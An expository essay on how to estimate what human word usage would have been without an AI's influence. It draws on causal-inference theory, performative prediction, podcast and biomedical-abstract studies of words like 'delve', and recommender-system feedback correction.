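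An added assumption can settle the question. Among speakers who applied the word before, all the unexposed still do, but only 24 in 54 of the exposed do. If the two groups were exchangeable given their earlier usage, the exposed would have kept the word too, and the answer is 70%. But under the drift model they were not exchangeable, so anyone who reports 70% has assumed that model is false. Adjusting for occupation gave 58% and adjusting for earlier usage gives 70%, and we can't tell from the records which adjustment, if either, was enough.

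### Why more observation does not help

Bareinboim and colleagues show that the kind of ambiguity in this example is normal. They sort questions about a system into three ascending layers: what one can observe, what would happen under an intervention, and what would have happened in cases where something else is known to have happened. In their *causal hierarchy theorem*, they prove that for almost every structural causal model, complete knowledge of one layer does not determine the layers above it. "Almost every" here means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception.

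The first layer alone never determines the second, because for any model there is another with identical observations but different effects of intervention. When the variables depend on each other, the proof builds the second model by letting one hidden variable drive all the others, as in the drift model.

An effect can also leave no trace in the records. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a population in which treatment and recovery look like two independent coin flips. These records fit a model in which the treatment is useless, but they also fit one in which treating everyone would raise recovery from one half to three quarters, because the patients it would help are the ones who never get it. So finding that exposed and unexposed speakers used "manipulation" at the same rate would not show that the AI had no influence.

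The theorem also limits what a more capable estimator could do. Bareinboim and colleagues note that if a language can express only questions at one layer, no amount of computation or data allows conclusions at a higher one. Even an AI far better at statistics than any human could not choose between the drift model and the AI model from the same data. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) quantifies the missing information. In the family of systems it constructs, the description needed to answer observational questions can stay constant while the description needed for interventional ones grows with the square of the system's size, even with infinite observational data. The paper suggests this is one reason that training a model to predict observations may not make it good at causal questions. This result describes a worst case and does not measure any actual AI.

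Records can reveal causes when combined with the right assumptions. The theorem rules out only getting the answer from observations alone, and Bareinboim and colleagues explicitly reject the reading that records can never reveal causes. Much of their field consists of finding assumptions that make the inference possible. One such assumption is a causal graph, which can specify which variables have no arrow between them. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) works on the remaining gap for simple deterministic models with the same history. It measures how far one has to move from what was observed before the models disagree.

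Despite its name, counterfactual usage belongs to the second layer when it means an average over the whole population, so a suitable experiment could in principle determine it. Questions about who changed and why belong to the third. Suppose an experiment showed that 70% of people would apply the word without the AI and 40% with it. That result would fit 30% of people dropping the word and nobody taking it up, but it would also fit 45% dropping it and 15% taking it up. Wang and colleagues point out that even randomised experiments don't recover how the two potential outcomes are paired within the same person. A deferential goal with a 50% threshold can be applied without that information.

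### When the AI's output depends only on the person

A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Predictions that influence what they predict are called *performative*. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, asked when records can separate the effect of such a prediction from the effect of the person's own characteristics. An AI whose behaviour depends on whom it is talking to presents a closely similar problem, in which the outcome is how that person later uses a word.

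They first consider an analyst who has the characteristics and the outcomes but no record of the predictions. Suppose that

outcome = (something depending on the person) + α × prediction + noise,

where α is the strength of the influence. The analyst learns to predict outcomes while one predictor is in use, and then applies what they learnt to a world with a different one. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that the extra error is at least a constant times α² times the average squared difference between the two predictors. An upper bound of the same form holds with a larger constant. For the usual squared error, both constants equal 1, so the extra error is exactly α² times that difference.

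We can treat the AI's absence as a second predictor that always outputs zero. If α is 0.5 and the AI's outputs are typically 40 points away from zero, an analyst who ignores the AI's influence will typically be 20 points off when estimating what people would have done without it. The error disappears only if the AI had no influence or its outputs were zero, and it is largest in the cases where the counterfactual matters most.

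Recording the predictions is necessary, but not always enough. Take the simplest case, where the prediction always equals a characteristic x of the person, and the outcome is bx plus a times the prediction. Since the prediction is x,

outcome = bx + ax = (a + b)x.

We can learn only the sum a + b from the data. Suppose x is how relaxed a person already was about tailored messages, and the AI mirrors its users by speaking of these messages exactly as warmly as they do. If the observed slope is 1, people may have kept their own attitudes (b = 1 and a = 0), or their later attitudes may have come entirely from the AI (b = 0 and a = 1). Without the AI, the outcome would be x in the first case and 0 in the second.

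The general result applies to every predictor that is a fixed function f of the recorded characteristics x, provided that the prediction has some effect on the outcome. If the true relationship is M(x, prediction), a model that uses only x and returns M(x, f(x)) fits every observation equally well, because the prediction is always f(x). Positivity fails completely, since people with the same x always receive the same prediction.

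A learning program will still choose one of the tied explanations. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested this with census data on income, simulated predictions and 200,000 training examples. When the data could not distinguish between the explanations, the program attributed the whole outcome to the prediction. After they switched to another predictor, the program did worse than one trained without the predictions.

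### Three ways out, and whether they apply to conversation

The first is *randomised predictions*. If people with the same characteristics sometimes get different predictions by chance, comparing them shows the predictions' effect. In the simulations, even a little noise in the predictions was enough. But the method extends to a new predictor only if, for every kind of person, the old predictor had some chance of producing the new one's outputs.

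The randomness in a chatbot's replies, which usually comes from choosing each word by a weighted draw, rarely provides the comparison needed to estimate how people would have used a word without the AI. Two random versions of an answer may be worded differently and still both call tailored messages "friendly reminders", and no version is the same as the AI never having existed. Influence also builds up over a conversation. If each reply has an even chance of being neutral about the word, twenty neutral replies in a row will occur in only about one in a million conversations. Withholding the AI from randomly chosen people would give a much better comparison, but ordinary records don't contain such an experiment.

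A second way out works if the predictor is *overparameterised*, meaning here that it is more complicated than people's own behaviour. Suppose the prediction is x + x² while people's own contribution is known to be a straight line, bx. Then

outcome = bx + a(x + x²) = (a + b)x + ax².

If people's own behaviour is linear in x, any curve in the outcome must have come from the prediction, so the coefficient of x² gives a, and subtracting a from the coefficient of x gives b. Language models are complicated, so a curved prediction is plausible, but people's own behaviour may be curved too. If that behaviour was x + x² and the AI had no effect, the same analysis would give a = 1 and b = 0 and wrongly attribute the whole outcome to the AI.

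Mendler-Dünner and colleagues think there is usually no reason for performative effects to have the same structure as the link between characteristics and outcomes. That seems fair for a bank's model of who will default. But developers train language models to imitate how people write, so the AI's use of "manipulation" is likely to vary between contexts in much the same way as people's use. I don't expect a pattern that only the AI could have produced, except perhaps in a few words and phrases it uses unusually often.

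The last solution uses *discrete outputs*. For example, a bank may turn a continuous score into a decision by approving loans above a cut-off and rejecting those below it. Applicants just above and just below the cut-off are nearly alike, so a jump in their outcomes there shows the effect of the decision. To extend the result to people far from the cut-off, we must assume that the effects of the person and of the decision simply add up.

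Text is discrete too, since it consists of separate words, but a conversation has no single cut-off with nearly identical people on either side, so the method is better suited to the decisions around a conversation. If a company admits users from the age of 18, for example, researchers could compare how people just above and just below that age use the word. They would learn about the AI's effect at around 18, but little about its effect on pensioners. They would also underestimate the effect on 18-year-olds if those users passed their word habits on to younger friends.

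All three results assume that each prediction affects only the person it is about. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) states this assumption in its definition of *outcome performativity*, under which the model leaves people's characteristics unchanged and affects a person's outcome only through the prediction for that person. An AI in conversation meets neither condition, because it changes characteristics it later reads, such as a user's writing style, and its users talk to each other. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that once people affect each other, changing the prediction for one person has a different effect from replacing the predictor for everyone. Counterfactual usage involves the second kind of change, because the AI is removed for everyone.

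### Why the outputs have to be logged

All of these methods need a record of the AI's output. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues present this as their main practical lesson and note that research datasets seldom include such a record. For a conversational AI, the log would need to contain the text, the date, the version of the system and whatever information the AI had about the user. Storing the probabilities of the replies it could have given would also help, because researchers could use them to find where chance created a fair comparison.

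Logging has to begin at deployment, because researchers can survey people about a word years later but can't reconstruct what an AI told those people, especially if the company has since withdrawn that version. The logs also contain private conversations, and the company that holds them may have an interest in the answer. They cover only what happens inside the app. If a user pastes a reply into a newsletter, the log records one reader, although the newsletter may have thousands.

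The data in the two-model example show only whether each speaker was exposed. With logs, researchers could also check whether the AI ever discussed tailored messages with group D. If it never did, and group D read nothing else the AI wrote, the AI model becomes hard to believe. If the AI told everyone in group D that the messages were friendly reminders, both models remain plausible, because people can hear an argument for a view they were about to adopt anyway.

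Recent theory has made progress on related problems but has not solved this one. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, provide confidence intervals for estimates made while predictions are changing what they predict. These intervals measure the part of the error that comes from limited data, which a larger sample would reduce. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, study how well findings about a sample, such as an app's existing users, extend to everyone else when both groups react to the predictions. In their worst case, the sample fulfils the predictions while the wider population does the opposite. They find a basic trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it.

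Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, approach the question by testing whether predictions have any effect at all. They argue that comparing outcomes across an expert's past predictions can't show this, since the expert chose the predictions by looking at the people. Their test assigns predictions by coin flip before anyone deploys a model. For a yes-or-no outcome with probabilities p and q under the two predictions, they estimate the number of people needed in each group as

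N = 3.841 × [2(p + q) − (p + q)²] / [2(p − q)²],

where 3.841 is the cut-off for a chi-squared test at the 5% level. The formula assumes that the effect is the same for all kinds of people. If the AI lowered the use of "manipulation" from 70% to 40%, about 22 people per group would do. If it lowered it from 50% to 49%, the figure is about 19,200. Even then the test would miss the effect about half the time, because the formula gives the size at which the expected difference only just reaches the cut-off.

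## Measured changes in language since ChatGPT

OpenAI's release of the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 gave researchers an unusual chance to estimate how people would have used words without a particular AI. ChatGPT gained more than 100 million users within two months, and its early versions used a few words, most famously "delve", far more often than people do. If people began to say "delve" more often after the release, ChatGPT is an obvious possible cause, but researchers still have to estimate how often people would have said it anyway.

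Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) made the most direct attempt at this in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, the current version of which has data up to April 2026. They chose speech because people in unscripted conversation have to find their own words, whereas a written text can include a chatbot's words that the writer hasn't adopted. For example, a scientist who asks ChatGPT to polish a paragraph may publish "delve" without having chosen it.

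Yakura and colleagues sampled English-language podcasts about science and technology, education, business and sport, along with a general sample, going back to January 2017. Software picked out episodes in which at least two people took turns speaking. A classifier trained on 399 episodes, which three people had rated for hesitations, repetitions and filler words, then removed conversations that sounded scripted. This left 824,634 episodes, or 737,083 hours of talk. They transcribed all of these with the same program. In YouTube's own transcripts, "um" suddenly becomes more common around May 2020, probably because YouTube changed its transcription software, and a researcher could mistake that for a change in how people talk.

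### Projecting "delve" without ChatGPT

The next step was to find the words that ChatGPT overuses. Yakura and colleagues asked three early GPT models, the language models behind ChatGPT, to polish, improve or rephrase scientific abstracts that people had written. They then compared each word's odds in the two sets of texts, where the odds are the share of texts containing the word divided by the share without it:

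GPT score = ln(odds in the edited texts ÷ odds in the originals).

A word that appeared in 1 in 1,000 originals and 1 in 20 edited versions would score about 4. "Delve" had the highest score, at above 4.

This design compares words rather than speakers, and high-scoring words count as exposed to the AI. Comparing exposed and unexposed speakers would have been difficult because people who have never used ChatGPT may pick up its words from people who have. Yakura and colleagues simulated this spread with 2,000 speakers and a single source that always used one word. Even speakers with no direct link to the source began to use the word more.

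To project each word's frequency, they used a *synthetic control*, a weighted mix of unaffected cases, fitted to the past of the affected case. Economists have used the method to estimate what cigarette sales in California would have been without its tobacco control programme, by mixing the sales of other states. Here the unaffected cases, called *donors*, are other words. For "delve", the procedure was as follows:

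1. Remove the 20 words closest in meaning to "delve".
2. Keep the half of the remaining words with GPT scores closest to zero, which ChatGPT neither overuses nor avoids.
3. From these, choose the 100 words whose frequency moved most like that of "delve" in the six years before the release.
4. Give each of the 100 a weight of zero or more, with the weights adding up to 1, so that the weighted average follows "delve" as closely as possible over those six years.
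5. Continue the same weighted average after the release, and compare it with how often people actually said "delve".

Frequency here is the share of a month's episodes that contain the word, on a logarithmic scale. The resulting mix for science and technology podcasts was 24% "arc", 20% "dose", 16% "convey", 12% "trauma" and 11% "Mars", with six other words making up the rest. These words are in the mix because their combined frequency rose and fell with that of "delve" for six years, not because their meanings are related to it. The method assumes that this pattern would have continued.

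With 100 donors to choose from, a weighted mix could match past usage by chance. Yakura and colleagues therefore smoothed the monthly figures before fitting, to keep the weights from reflecting random variation, and repeated the analysis with only ten donors. The gap between the actual and projected use of "delve" remained.

### The rise and fall of "delve"

The table shows how far the use of "delve" was above or below the projection, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The first period is roughly December 2023 to May 2024.

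| Podcasts | Months 13–18 after release | November 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% (+22% to +63%) | −15% (−35% to +8%) |
| Education | +32% (−5% to +75%) | −11% (−40% to +31%) |
| Business | +31% (0% to +67%) | −30% (−50% to +3%) |
| Sport | −7% (−40% to +41%) | −38% (−68% to +13%) |
| General sample | +9% (−15% to +32%) | −35% (−57% to −7%) |

To see whether chance could explain the rise in science and technology podcasts, Yakura and colleagues ran a *placebo test*. They repeated the procedure for each of the 100 donor words as if ChatGPT had overused it, and measured how much less accurate the projection became after the release. Accuracy fell more for "delve" than for any donor word, which gives a p-value of about 0.01 (1 in 101), the lowest the test can produce. The evidence is much weaker for the other podcasts. Education and business podcasts show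 increases of a similar size but with wide intervals, and the general sample is compatible with no rise.

The gap peaked around the middle of 2024 and then reversed. By then, the press and social media had made "delve" well known as a sign of AI writing, so people may have started to avoid it. OpenAI's models had also changed. When GPT-3.5 Turbo edited preprint abstracts, the odds of "delve" were about 380 times those in the originals, compared with 0.7 times for GPT-5.

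The later fall may itself be an effect of the AI, since people may avoid a word that makes them sound like a chatbot. By the estimate for the general sample, people would now be saying "delve" about 1.5 times as often without ChatGPT (1 ÷ 0.65). An estimator who assumed that people always copy an AI would lower today's figure when it should be raised.

### Donor words that ChatGPT may also have changed

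Yakura and colleagues name three assumptions behind their estimate: speakers did not change their usage in anticipation of ChatGPT's release, the mix of donor words closely fits the earlier years, and the release did not affect the donor words. The first two are fairly safe, since few people expected ChatGPT and the fit can be inspected. The researchers call the third, the absence of interference, the binding assumption, because ChatGPT might shift a whole language and not only the words it overuses most.

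On a logarithmic scale, the problem is simple:

measured gap = effect on "delve" − weighted average effect on the donors.

The podcast data can't show whether ChatGPT also changed how common the donor words were. If it didn't, the 44% gap is its effect on "delve". If it made the donor words 10% more common, the true effect is 58% (1.44 × 1.10). If it made them 10% less common, the true effect is 30% (1.44 × 0.90).

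Near-synonyms would make particularly bad donors. Suppose "delve" would have stayed level without ChatGPT, but rose by 20% because speakers said it in place of "explore", which fell by 10%. A projection based on "explore" would also fall by 10%, and the measured gap would be 33% (1.20 ÷ 0.90) instead of 20%. The gap would wrongly include the AI's influence on "explore". The procedure therefore begins by removing the words closest in meaning to the target word.

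However, leaving out words like "explore" can bias the estimate. Suppose podcasts had become more investigative. "Explore" and "delve" would both have risen, while "dose" and "Mars" would not, so comparing "delve" with the synthetic control would make its rise look like an effect of ChatGPT. When Yakura and colleagues ran the analysis without either of the filters against interference, the gap remained, but the p-value rose from 0.01 to 0.05.

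They argue that even if ChatGPT affected the donors, a gap between words it overuses and words it doesn't would still show that its preferences had reached human speech. That defends their main claim well, but the difference between two groups of words would not be enough for a deferential goal, which needs an estimate of how often people would have used the words without the AI.

### The wider vocabulary and an experiment

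Yakura and colleagues repeated the analysis for 3,535 words in science and technology podcasts, because "delve" could have been an unrepresentative choice. For each word, they estimated how much the slope of the gap between actual and projected use changed at ChatGPT's release. Of the 36 words in the top 1% of GPT scores, 28 rose relative to their projections (13 clearly) and 8 fell (2 clearly). The average change in slope for these 36 words was 0.030 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, so their use began growing about 7% a year faster than projected. The average was 0.013 for the top 10% and 0.004 for the whole vocabulary. Leaving out "delve" hardly changed the results.

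They also moved the supposed starting date through the data month by month. For the 28 dates more than 18 months before ChatGPT's release, the average change in slope for the top words was close to zero. It rose only once the 18 months after the supposed date included the release. People seem to have taken up some of ChatGPT's words without dropping the ones it avoids, which did not become rarer in speech.

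The GPT score is essential because a method that attributed every break in late 2022 to ChatGPT would be wrong about many words. The clearest declines were in "pandemic", "vaccine", "corona" and "virus", which were fading with the news about COVID-19. "GPU" and "python" rose with the interest in machine learning, although ChatGPT doesn't overuse them.

A preregistered experiment with 496 people tested whether conversation with a chatbot can change someone's choice of words. Each participant played a game in which a chatbot described pictures, using one word, chosen at random, from each of several pairs of synonyms, such as "mug" and "cup" or "repair" and "fix". The participants then spent three minutes on unrelated puzzles and described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used a given word 58% of the time if their chatbot had used it, and 23% of the time if it had used the synonym.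 Only 15 participants noticed the pattern in the chatbot's vocabulary.

Random assignment rules out confounding, so the chatbots caused the difference. The difference lasted at least a few minutes, but languages change over years. Every participant had a chatbot that used either "mug" or "cup", so the experiment doesn't show how many people would have said "mug" without AI.

### A smaller study with a more cautious conclusion

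In *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) analysed 22 million words from conversational science and technology podcasts. They took equal numbers of episodes of each podcast from before and after 2022 and counted uses of 20 words that earlier research had linked to AI. On a weighted average, these words became about 23% more frequent, a statistically significant increase. The 87 synonyms of AI-linked words that they used as a baseline became only about 3% more frequent, a change that could easily be due to chance.

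Fourteen of the 20 words became more frequent, five of them significantly, and six became less frequent, two of them significantly. "Surpass" and "boast" more than doubled. "Delve" rose by 47%, close to the estimate by Yakura and colleagues, but the increase was not significant because the word occurred only about 30 times before and 50 times after. "Realm" fell, although it is one of the best-known AI words. Anderson and colleagues conclude that human word choice has converged with that of AI "moderately and selectively".

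Anderson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the change. "There is no counterfactual", they write, and similar patterns might have emerged without AI. Some of the words were already becoming more common in scientific writing before ChatGPT, which may have amplified a natural trend like the ones that spread "touch base" and "awesome". "Align" may have risen because people on technology podcasts now talk about aligning AI with human values. To establish the cause, the researchers would want to follow speakers for years and record how much AI-written language each one encountered.

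Later papers may describe these results less cautiously. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites both podcast studies and describes the second as finding "the same convergence". The average changes are in the same direction, but the studies disagree on particular words. Yakura and colleagues found that "crucial" and "groundbreaking" rose relative to their projections, while Anderson and colleagues found that "crucial" fell by 25% and "groundbreaking" by 41%. This may be partly because Yakura and colleagues compared each word's use with a projection, while Anderson and colleagues compared it with the word's own past use. Anderson and colleagues also had far less data.

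Anderson and colleagues use synonyms as a baseline, comparing "delve" with "explore" and "investigate", because a change of topic should affect all three. Yakura and colleagues exclude synonyms from their baseline because ChatGPT may have affected them. The near-zero average for the 87 synonyms is mildly reassuring for both approaches because it shows no sign that speakers were dropping these words in large numbers.

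### How far the podcast evidence goes

Anderson and colleagues are right that nobody has observed speech in a world without ChatGPT, and a synthetic control can only estimate it under assumptions. Still, the evidence favours the view that ChatGPT changed how people in science and technology podcasts talk. Natural drift could explain the whole change only if it sped up around the release date, and sped up most for the words that GPT models overuse most. A trend already under way should show up in the six years of data used to fit each projection. The experiment also showed that people pick up words from chatbots without noticing.

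The evidence is much less precise about the size of the effect. For "delve" in its best-documented category, the interval runs from 22% to 63%, and it doesn't allow for interference. Single words are also hard to project. Across all 3,535 words, the typical change in slope after the release, ignoring its direction, was 0.015 a year, half the average rise for the top 1%. Most of these words are not ones ChatGPT overuses, so much of that movement probably has other causes. A change of that size, continued for three years, would put a projection off by about 11%. Such estimates are more useful for showing that an AI influenced a group of words than for determining the level of any one word.

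The estimate also includes the effects of everything that followed ChatGPT's release, such as rival chatbots and the public argument about "delve". The projection is therefore closest to a world with no such systems, and comparing it with actual language use can't isolate the influence of one company's AI.

### Excess words in scientific writing

The evidence from scientific writing is far larger but harder to interpret. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, adapted a method from research on the pandemic, which compared actual deaths with the number expected from earlier years. They counted words in 15.1 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024. For each word, they projected the share of abstracts that would have contained it in 2024 from its shares in 2021 and 2022:

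expected share in 2024 = share in 2022 + 2 × (share in 2022 − share in 2021).

If a word had become rarer between 2021 and 2022, they assumed it would stay at its 2022 level. For a word that rose from 3.0% to 3.5% of abstracts, the formula gives 4.5% for 2024. If 10% of abstracts that year contained it, the excess would be 5.5 percentage points.

In abstracts published in 2024, "delves" was 28 times as common as expected, and the share containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected. Combining many such words, Kobak and colleagues estimate that AI had processed at least 13.5% of that year's abstracts.

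Applying the same formula to every year from 2013 gives a rough measure of natural drift. From 2013 to 2019, no word exceeded its expected share by more than one percentage point. The number of excess words reached 190 in a year during the pandemic and 454 in 2024. The pandemic words nearly all related to subject matter, such as "remdesivir". Those of 2024 were nearly all stylistic, such as "intricate" and "notably", so a new disease or discovery would not explain their rise.

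Engineering abstracts show a similar break. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) measured how far the language of abstracts departed from the expected trend in each year from 2005 to 2025, and found shifts after 2023 that had no precedent in the abstracts it studied.

But a break in word frequencies isn't enough to tell how many texts an AI wrote or edited. Kobak and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate words that a chatbot put into an abstract from words that scientists learnt from chatbots and then wrote themselves. They expect the effect on scientists' own writing to be much smaller and slower.

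This distinction matters for a deferential goal, since a sentence that a chatbot wrote is not evidence of how people use words. It also complicates the latest estimates. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, use the equation

q = (1 − β) × p_human + β × p_AI,

where q is the share of all papers that contain a given word, β is the share of papers written with AI help, and p_human and p_AI are the shares containing the word among papers written without and with that help. Since p_AI can't exceed 1, β must be at least (q − p_human) ÷ (1 − p_human). In December 2025 the word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, and the trend from 2018 to 2022 projected 33%. That gives at least 0.17 ÷ 0.67, or 25%. With many words at once and the full text of papers, the estimate for that month reaches 89%.

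However, the 33% is a projection of how many abstracts would have contained "these" if AI had never existed, while the equation requires the share of abstracts now written without AI that contain it. The two are equal only if AI has not changed how people write by themselves. If scientists had picked up "these" from reading AI-assisted papers, so that 40% of unaided abstracts now contained it, the bound would fall from 25% to 0.10 ÷ 0.60, or 17%. If they had begun to avoid the word, the bound would be higher than 25%. Holzwarth and colleagues recognise that people may copy AI words or avoid them, and that it is unclear which effect is stronger. They describe the projection as "more tenuous" the further it gets from 2022.

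### Records from before ChatGPT

If AI helped to write most recent papers, older texts look like a cleaner record of human usage. The wordfreq project estimated how common words were in dozens of languages, using sources such as websites, subtitles and social media. Its data goes up to only about 2021. In 2024 its maintainer, Robyn Speer, announced that she would stop updating it because AI-generated text had filled the web and made it an unreliable record of how people write.

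A frozen collection of text describes only past usage, so anyone using it has to judge how quickly it goes out of date. The figures from Kobak and colleagues suggest that the frequency of most words in biomedical abstracts barely changes in an ordinary year. But a projection made in 2019 would have missed the rise of "pandemic" and "mask" in 2020. A large event after 2022 would make a projection from 2022 wrong in the same way, whether or not AI had influenced the language.

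Changes in a word's meaning are harder to measure than changes in its frequency. Linguists often use *word embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent a word based on the words that appear near it. If a word appears near different words in texts from the 1990s than in texts from the 1890s, its meaning has probably changed. Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2016) used this method in *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change* and reported that frequent words change meaning more slowly than rare ones.

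Dubossarsky, Weinshall and Grossman (2017), in *Outta Control*, objected that such a law needs a control condition. They shuffled texts between periods to remove any real change over time, ran the same analysis, and still found much of the relationship between frequency and change. Embeddings of rare words are noisier, and the noise looks like a change of meaning. Yakura and colleagues cite the 2016 study when they say that their words belong to a frequency range where natural change is slow. That claim, which their placebo tests don't depend on, is weaker than their other evidence, both because of this criticism and because the 2016 study concerned changes in meaning, while they measured frequency.

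A *language model with an early cut-off*, trained only on text from before a certain date, is a more flexible record than a collection of texts, because researchers can question it about cases that none of the texts mention. Older models are also useful as measuring tools. Yakura and colleagues found the near-synonyms of "delve" with embeddings trained on news articles from before ChatGPT, so ChatGPT had no influence on which words counted as close in meaning.

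Neither kind of record can settle how people would have judged a new case. Suppose that whenever a lonely user tries to log off, his AI companion tells him it will miss him. Texts from before 2022 describe friends who make each other feel guilty, which people often call manipulation, and shops that offer departing customers a discount, which they usually don't call manipulation. The companion resembles both. Two models might fit those texts equally well and give different answers about the companion, and there are no human judgements from the time to check them against.

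Researchers could test the method on the past by training a model on texts up to 2010, asking it about things that first appeared between 2010 and 2022, and comparing its answers with what people actually said. Good results would show that the model can extend old usage to new cases in a period before chatbots. They would be weaker evidence about cases as unfamiliar as the AI companion.

Some cases exist only because of the AI. Yakura and colleagues found that "prompt" became more common after 2022 as people began to talk about writing instructions for chatbots. In a world without chatbots, nobody would have needed a name for such an instruction. Here, counterfactual usage can only mean what people from that world would say if someone described the case to them, and their answer may depend on the description.

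### Frequency and what words apply to

The podcast and abstract studies mostly measure how often people use words, while the rule about personalised messages depends on which messages people would call manipulation. "Delve" became more common in podcasts, but there is no evidence that it acquired a new meaning. In the experiment, participants changed whether they called the same object a "mug" or a "cup", but nobody tested whether they had changed their minds about which objects are mugs.

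Yakura and colleagues' counting method also hides new meanings. "Swift" can refer to a singer, a programming language or a banking network, so they had another language model, Qwen3, compare each use of a word with its dictionary senses. They counted only senses that appeared in both human texts and GPT-edited ones, and discarded uses that were not in the dictionary. This filter is sensible for measuring how often people say "swift" to mean fast, but it would also remove evidence that speakers had begun to use a word in a new sense.

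In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) studied the contexts in which words appear as well as their frequency, which comes closer to measuring changes in meaning. They compared about 20,000 papers on language technology from 2020 to 2022 with about 17,500 from mid-2023 to the end of 2024. The frequency of 13% of words had changed significantly. They also measured each word's average similarity to its 100 nearest neighbours in an embedding. A rise in this figure suggests that writers now use the word in a narrower range of contexts, and a fall suggests a wider range. The figure rose for some words and fell for others, and words that had become more frequent tended to have spread to more contexts.

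The correlation was weak, at −0.26, and the same question about a control condition applies, since it links frequency to a measure taken from embeddings. Miletić and Falk also had GPT-3.5 improve 3,000 older passages and found similar stylistic preferences, such as "enhance" in place of "improve", which supports their view that the new style came from AI. But a word's contexts can also change because papers cover different subjects. If more papers discuss chatbots, "prompt" will appear near different words even if every author still agrees on what counts as a prompt.

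None of these studies asked people, before and after exposure to an AI, whether a word fits a fixed set of cases. Without such answers, a count of "manipulation" in podcasts would be weak evidence of whether people would apply the word to the personalised message. The method behind the "delve" estimate could in principle use survey answers instead of word counts. It would need years of answers about the same message from before the AI's release, and answers about other words or cases that the AI had not affected.

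## Subtracting an influence by modelling it

A synthetic control needs words that the AI has not affected. If there are none, a researcher can assume a model of how the AI changes people's usage, and work backwards from today's usage to what it would have been without the AI. Most work of this kind concerns *recommender systems*, the software that picks which films, songs or products to show each person. The problem is similar because people's ratings and choices reflect both their own tastes and what the system showed them.

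The simplest mechanism is a pull towards a number on the screen. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* reports lab experiments from 2013 in which viewers' own ratings moved towards the rating that a recommender displayed. The effect was linear. Suppose that people move a fixed fraction k of the way from their own opinion to the displayed rating. Then

own opinion = (submitted rating − k × displayed rating) ÷ (1 − k).

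If someone sees five stars and submits 3.5, her own opinion was 3 stars if k is a quarter and 2 stars if k is a half. Her rating fits both, so the researcher has to estimate k from other data, such as an experiment that varies the displayed rating.

### Separating true ratings from recommended ones

Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017), in *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, tried to do this for a whole table of ratings, with a row for each user and a column for each item. They start from the equation

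observed ratings = true ratings + recommended ratings.

The true ratings still include the influence of advertisements and friends, just as counterfactual usage still includes everything except the AI. Sinha and colleagues say that recovering them from the observed ratings is "impossible without strong modeling assumptions", since any rating could equally well be a true one or the recommender's doing. They also call the true ratings "a convenient fiction", meaning an idealised table that is useful for the analysis. Their five assumptions are roughly these:

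1. The recommender predicts a user's rating of an item from that user's ratings of similar items. If the user follows the recommendation and agrees with it, the prediction enters the table and feeds into later predictions.
2. Nobody knows which recommendations each user followed, so a probability can stand in for that information.
3. Each user's average rating, and the overall size of each item's ratings, are about the same in the observed table as in the true one.
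4. A single number α, above 0 and at most 1, describes the strength of the feedback. The first round of feedback has weight α, the second α², and so on.
5. The rounds shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite.

The last three assumptions imply that the recommender's effects don't dominate people's tastes. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this is reasonable over a short time, or when tastes matter much more than recommendations. It is less reasonable for an AI that most of a population has talked to for years.

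The correction uses *singular value decomposition*, a standard way to split a table into patterns. One pattern might link people who like horror to horror films, and its *singular value* σ is its strength. Under the five assumptions, feedback leaves the patterns unchanged but makes each one stronger:

σ_observed = σ_true ÷ (1 − α × σ_true²).

Solving this for σ_true gives the formula that Sinha and colleagues prove:

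σ_true = √(1 ÷ (4α²σ_observed²) + 1 ÷ α) − 1 ÷ (2ασ_observed).

Suppose that α is 1 and the observed table has two patterns, with strengths 1.2 and 0.375. The formula gives true strengths of 0.67 and 0.33. The first pattern is therefore 3.2 times as strong as the second in the observed ratings but only twice as strong in the true ones. The correction shrinks strong tastes more than weak ones because this kind of feedback amplifies them more.

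If α is 0.5, the same observed table gives true strengths of 0.81 and 0.35, a ratio of 2.3. Both versions of the true ratings reproduce the observed ones exactly, so we can't tell from the table which value of α is right. On real data, Sinha and colleagues set α to 1 because this makes recommended ratings stand out most clearly. That is sensible for spotting which items a recommender pushed, but it means they assume the strength of the influence instead of estimating it.

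A dataset's score is the fraction of its ratings that stray from a straight line when the corrected ratings are plotted against the observed ones. Without a recommender, the ratings should lie close to that line.

| Dataset | Score |
|---|---|
| Jester (jokes), two versions | 0.05 and 0.04 |
| MusicLab (songs), without download counts | 0.11 |
| MusicLab (songs), with download counts | 0.15 |
| Fine Foods | 0.12 |
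| Wine Ratings | 0.16 |
| RateBeer and BeerAdvocate | 0.15 and 0.22 |
| Netflix (films and television) | 0.27 |
| MovieLens (films), smallest to largest version | 0.28, 0.30 and 0.38 |

MusicLab was an online experiment in which some visitors could see how often others had downloaded each song. Its scores are in the expected order, and Jester's low score is also expected if, as Sinha and colleagues assume, it had no recommender. But the score of 0.11 for visitors who saw no download counts is close to the 0.12 for food reviews, so a score of that size needn't mean much influence. Jester is also a doubtful control. R Documentation's *Jester Dataset* describes ratings of 100 jokes by 24,983 people, about the number of users in the first version above, and attributes them to the "Jester Online Joke Recommender System". Either that recommender had little effect on the ratings or the method failed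 to detect its effect.

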